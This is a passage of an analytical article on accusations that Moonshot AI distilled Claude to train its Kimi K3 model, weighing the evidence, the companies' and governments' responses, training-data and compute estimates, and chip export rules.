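The episode also doesn't mean that Claude wrote most of Kimi's answers. If the forwarded requests averaged 12,000 tokens, like the Kimi prompts that Moonshot sampled in 2024, they came to about 360 million tokens a day. Moonshot's system was already processing more than 100 billion a day by early 2025. Moonshot also can't substitute Claude's answers when companies such as Fireworks run K3 from the downloaded weights.

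### How far to trust the accuser

Anthropic, the source of these numbers, competes with Moonshot. K3's output costs less than a third as much as Fable 5's, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to make customers wary of Moonshot. It also has a political reason, because it supports US controls on chip exports. In its February post, Anthropic argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when some of that progress comes from American models.

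Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic has not published the account records behind it. But the company is in the best position to know who uses Claude, and it made specific claims that could embarrass it if they were false.

Others have since accused Moonshot. On 8 September, US law-enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of large-scale distillation, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of the month, Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). OpenAI has its own records, so its accusation could be valuable confirmation, though it too competes with Moonshot. The government's statement may be less independent, because Anthropic says it shares findings with the authorities.

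### Moonshot's reply and the dispute over Fable

None of the three companies had responded publicly to the February accusation when TechInformed published its article. The best-known reply from inside Moonshot came in July and was to the White House rather than Anthropic.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. He presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's answers to train K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). The next day Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," Xian wrote sarcastically, as quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

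Xian's dates are doubtful. K3 came out on 16 July, and 1 July appears to be when Fable 5 returned, after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models on 12 June. Moonshot could have had access to Fable before the withdrawal. The joke also assumes that distillation means building a model from scratch. A company can train an existing model on another model's answers in much less time, so two weeks would not rule out some late use of Fable.

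Anthropic's September report gives a stronger reason to doubt what Kratsios said. According to the report, the vast majority of the requests in the ten-day episode went to Opus, a less powerful line of Claude models. The only distillation attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports the general accusation against Moonshot, but not the claim that the company targeted Fable.

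Shen also quotes AI experts who called the American claims "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. The copyright point is a reasonable answer to officials who spoke of theft, but a weaker one to Anthropic, which accuses Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts and breaking its terms of service.

### Beijing's denials and its investigation

The Chinese government has consistently called the accusations groundless. In July it said the country's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). On 9 September Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, attributed that progress to self-reliance and international cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making false accusations. The Commerce Ministry said the American officials'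 claims had no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports. These statements are general and do not explain the traffic that Anthropic says it found.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, however, began investigating an issue raised in Anthropic's September report, whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

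Two of Anthropic's examples illustrate the concern. In one, a user with likely links to the Chinese military, believing they were using Kimi, asked for an analysis of surveillance data about one person. The data included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. In the other, an engineer working on a system for a large state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. If Moonshot forwarded these requests, it gave an American company information that Beijing would want to keep from it.

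Stan (2026) writes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report but quickly concentrated on these two. Alibaba's distillation campaign was much larger, at more than 151 million exchanges, but Anthropic's report does not describe Alibaba forwarding its own customers' requests. The choice of targets suggests that the regulator was mainly interested in where Chinese data had gone, not in whether Chinese companies had copied Claude.

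Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees, according to Sputnik. As of 22 September, the investigation was still open, the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The regulator can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court.

The investigation gives Anthropic's account some indirect support, since officials thought the claims were worth checking in person. But it does not confirm those claims, because a regulator has good reason to investigate a possible leak of military data even if it doubts the source.

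### How much 23 million exchanges could teach a model

Anthropic does not give the length of the exchanges. If each one had 2,000 tokens, the September total would be

23 million × 2,000 = 46 billion tokens

Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so this is about 0.3% of K2's training text. An agent's exchanges can be much longer because each request may include the record of earlier steps, so the table also shows the result for 20,000 tokens.

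| Length of an exchange | February total | September total | Both, as a share of K2's training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 6.8 billion tokens | 46 billion tokens | 0.3% |
| 20,000 tokens | 68 billion tokens | 460 billion tokens | 3.4% |

Even the higher estimate is too small to account for most of what Kimi learned in pre-training, and much of the text counted would have been requests rather than Claude's own writing. Moonshot still needed its own data, model design and computing power.

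Post-training uses far fewer examples than pre-training, mainly to teach a model to apply knowledge it already has. For K2, Moonshot produced tens of thousands of examples of tool use. If it kept only one in a hundred of the 23 million exchanges, it would have 230,000. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to turn several existing small models into reasoning models.

Examples from a stronger model can also make reinforcement learning work on harder problems. With Moonshot's method, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If it makes eight attempts at each problem, each with a 0.1% chance of success, it will get at least one right answer on fewer than 1% of problems. If training on good examples first raises that chance to 10%, it will get at least one on about 57% of them, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further.

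Claude's reasoning would be especially useful for training a student model because it shows the steps behind a final answer, including how to notice and correct a mistake. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it does not describe the experiments in its report, so the size of the gains is unclear.

The number of training examples could be lower or higher than the 23 million exchanges. Anthropic says Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of the forwarded exchanges, and some of those would have been too poor or too similar to be useful. But Anthropic also says Moonshot got some of Claude's reasoning by other means, and the 23 million may not include that reasoning.

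The final stage of K3's training probably did not use Claude. It combined nine of Moonshot's own models by a method that requires the teacher model's probability for every token, and Claude's customers receive only text. But Moonshot could have included Claude's answers in the examples K3 learned from earlier, before reinforcement learning.

### Whether the dates fit

Anthropic's February post gives no dates for the first campaign. Moonshot had released K2.5 about four weeks before the post, so the exchanges could have contributed to that model, to K2.6 in April, or to neither. The skills Anthropic lists match K2.5's main improvements fairly well, including its ability to work with images, but this is weak evidence because every leading AI company was working on the same skills.

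The September figures cover May to July, and K3 came out on 16 July. If Moonshot sent requests at a steady rate, about 19 million of the 23 million exchanges took place before the launch. The rest came too late for the launch but could have helped with K3.1 Pro in October.

Moonshot has not published a timeline of K3's training. But post-training follows pre-training, so Moonshot must have done much of the post-training in the weeks or months before the launch. The period described in Anthropic's report therefore very probably overlaps with post-training, when Claude's answers would have been most useful.

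This shows that Moonshot could have used them for K3, but not that it did. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training "its models" on Claude's reasoning but does not name K3. In accusing Alibaba, it names three versions of the company's Qwen model. If Anthropic's records are accurate, using Claude's outputs in post-training most likely improved Kimi at some tasks. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much worse K3 would have been without them.

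### The chips behind K3

Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia's H800 chips but has not said which chips it used to train K3. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot could use 20,000 Nvidia H200 chips through Alibaba Cloud and also had access to chips in southeast Asia. Alibaba, one of Moonshot's investors, denied the report.

That many H200s would have been plenty. If K3 learned from as much text as K2, its pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations. An H200 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Assuming that the chips reached 40% of that speed, the time needed is

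10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 million seconds

or about two weeks. Twice as much text would take about a month. The calculation leaves out failed runs, experiments and reinforcement learning, which could together need more computing power than the final run. The table applies it to other Nvidia chips and gives the US rules on selling them to China in early 2026.

| Chip | Pre-training time with 20,000 chips | Sale to China |
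|---|---|---|
| H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market | About 14 weeks | Possible with a licence |
| H800, which has slower links between chips | About 2 weeks | Effectively barred since late 2023 |
| H200 | About 2 weeks | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| B200, from the newer Blackwell generation | Under 1 week | Licences normally refused |

Moonshot therefore didn't need the most restricted chips to train a model of K3's size. It could have used H800s bought before the ban, licensed H200s or, given more time, H20s. So K3 is poor evidence that Moonshot broke the export rules, but it doesn't show that the company followed them.

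The United States requires a licence to ship its most advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. But the rules mainly cover the sale and shipment of hardware, so a Chinese company could generally rent computing time from the foreign owner of a data centre without a licence. Whether Moonshot's access in southeast Asia was lawful depends on who owned the chips, how they got there and what Moonshot paid for. Kratsios accused the company of obtaining restricted chips abroad, which could mean either smuggling or an ordinary rental.

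K3's published test results show that Moonshot used H20s for one test, but they do not show which chips it used to train the model.

Moonshot also partners with Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The partnership could reduce Moonshot's need for American chips, especially for answering customers' requests, because moving a finished model to different chips is usually easier than training a new one on them. But it is not evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Huawei hardware.

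### Questions for Kimi's American users

A US House committee also questioned American companies that use Kimi, including the maker of Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on K2.5.

The risk to these companies depends on how they use Moonshot's models. A business that sends requests to Moonshot's own service has to trust Moonshot with their contents. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot may have passed some requests to another company without saying so. Anthropic says that conversations from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi contained names, email addresses and company data, and that many came through services popular in the United States and Europe.

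A business can avoid sending Moonshot any of this by running the weights on its own computers or, as Cursor did, paying an American company to run them. It still can't inspect Moonshot's training data, so it has to test the model for hidden faults itself.

Running K3 in the United States also doesn't end every tie with Moonshot. K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to pay Moonshot up to 30% of the revenue. If the US government banned payments to Moonshot, those companies might have to stop selling K3 even if no customer data had left the country.
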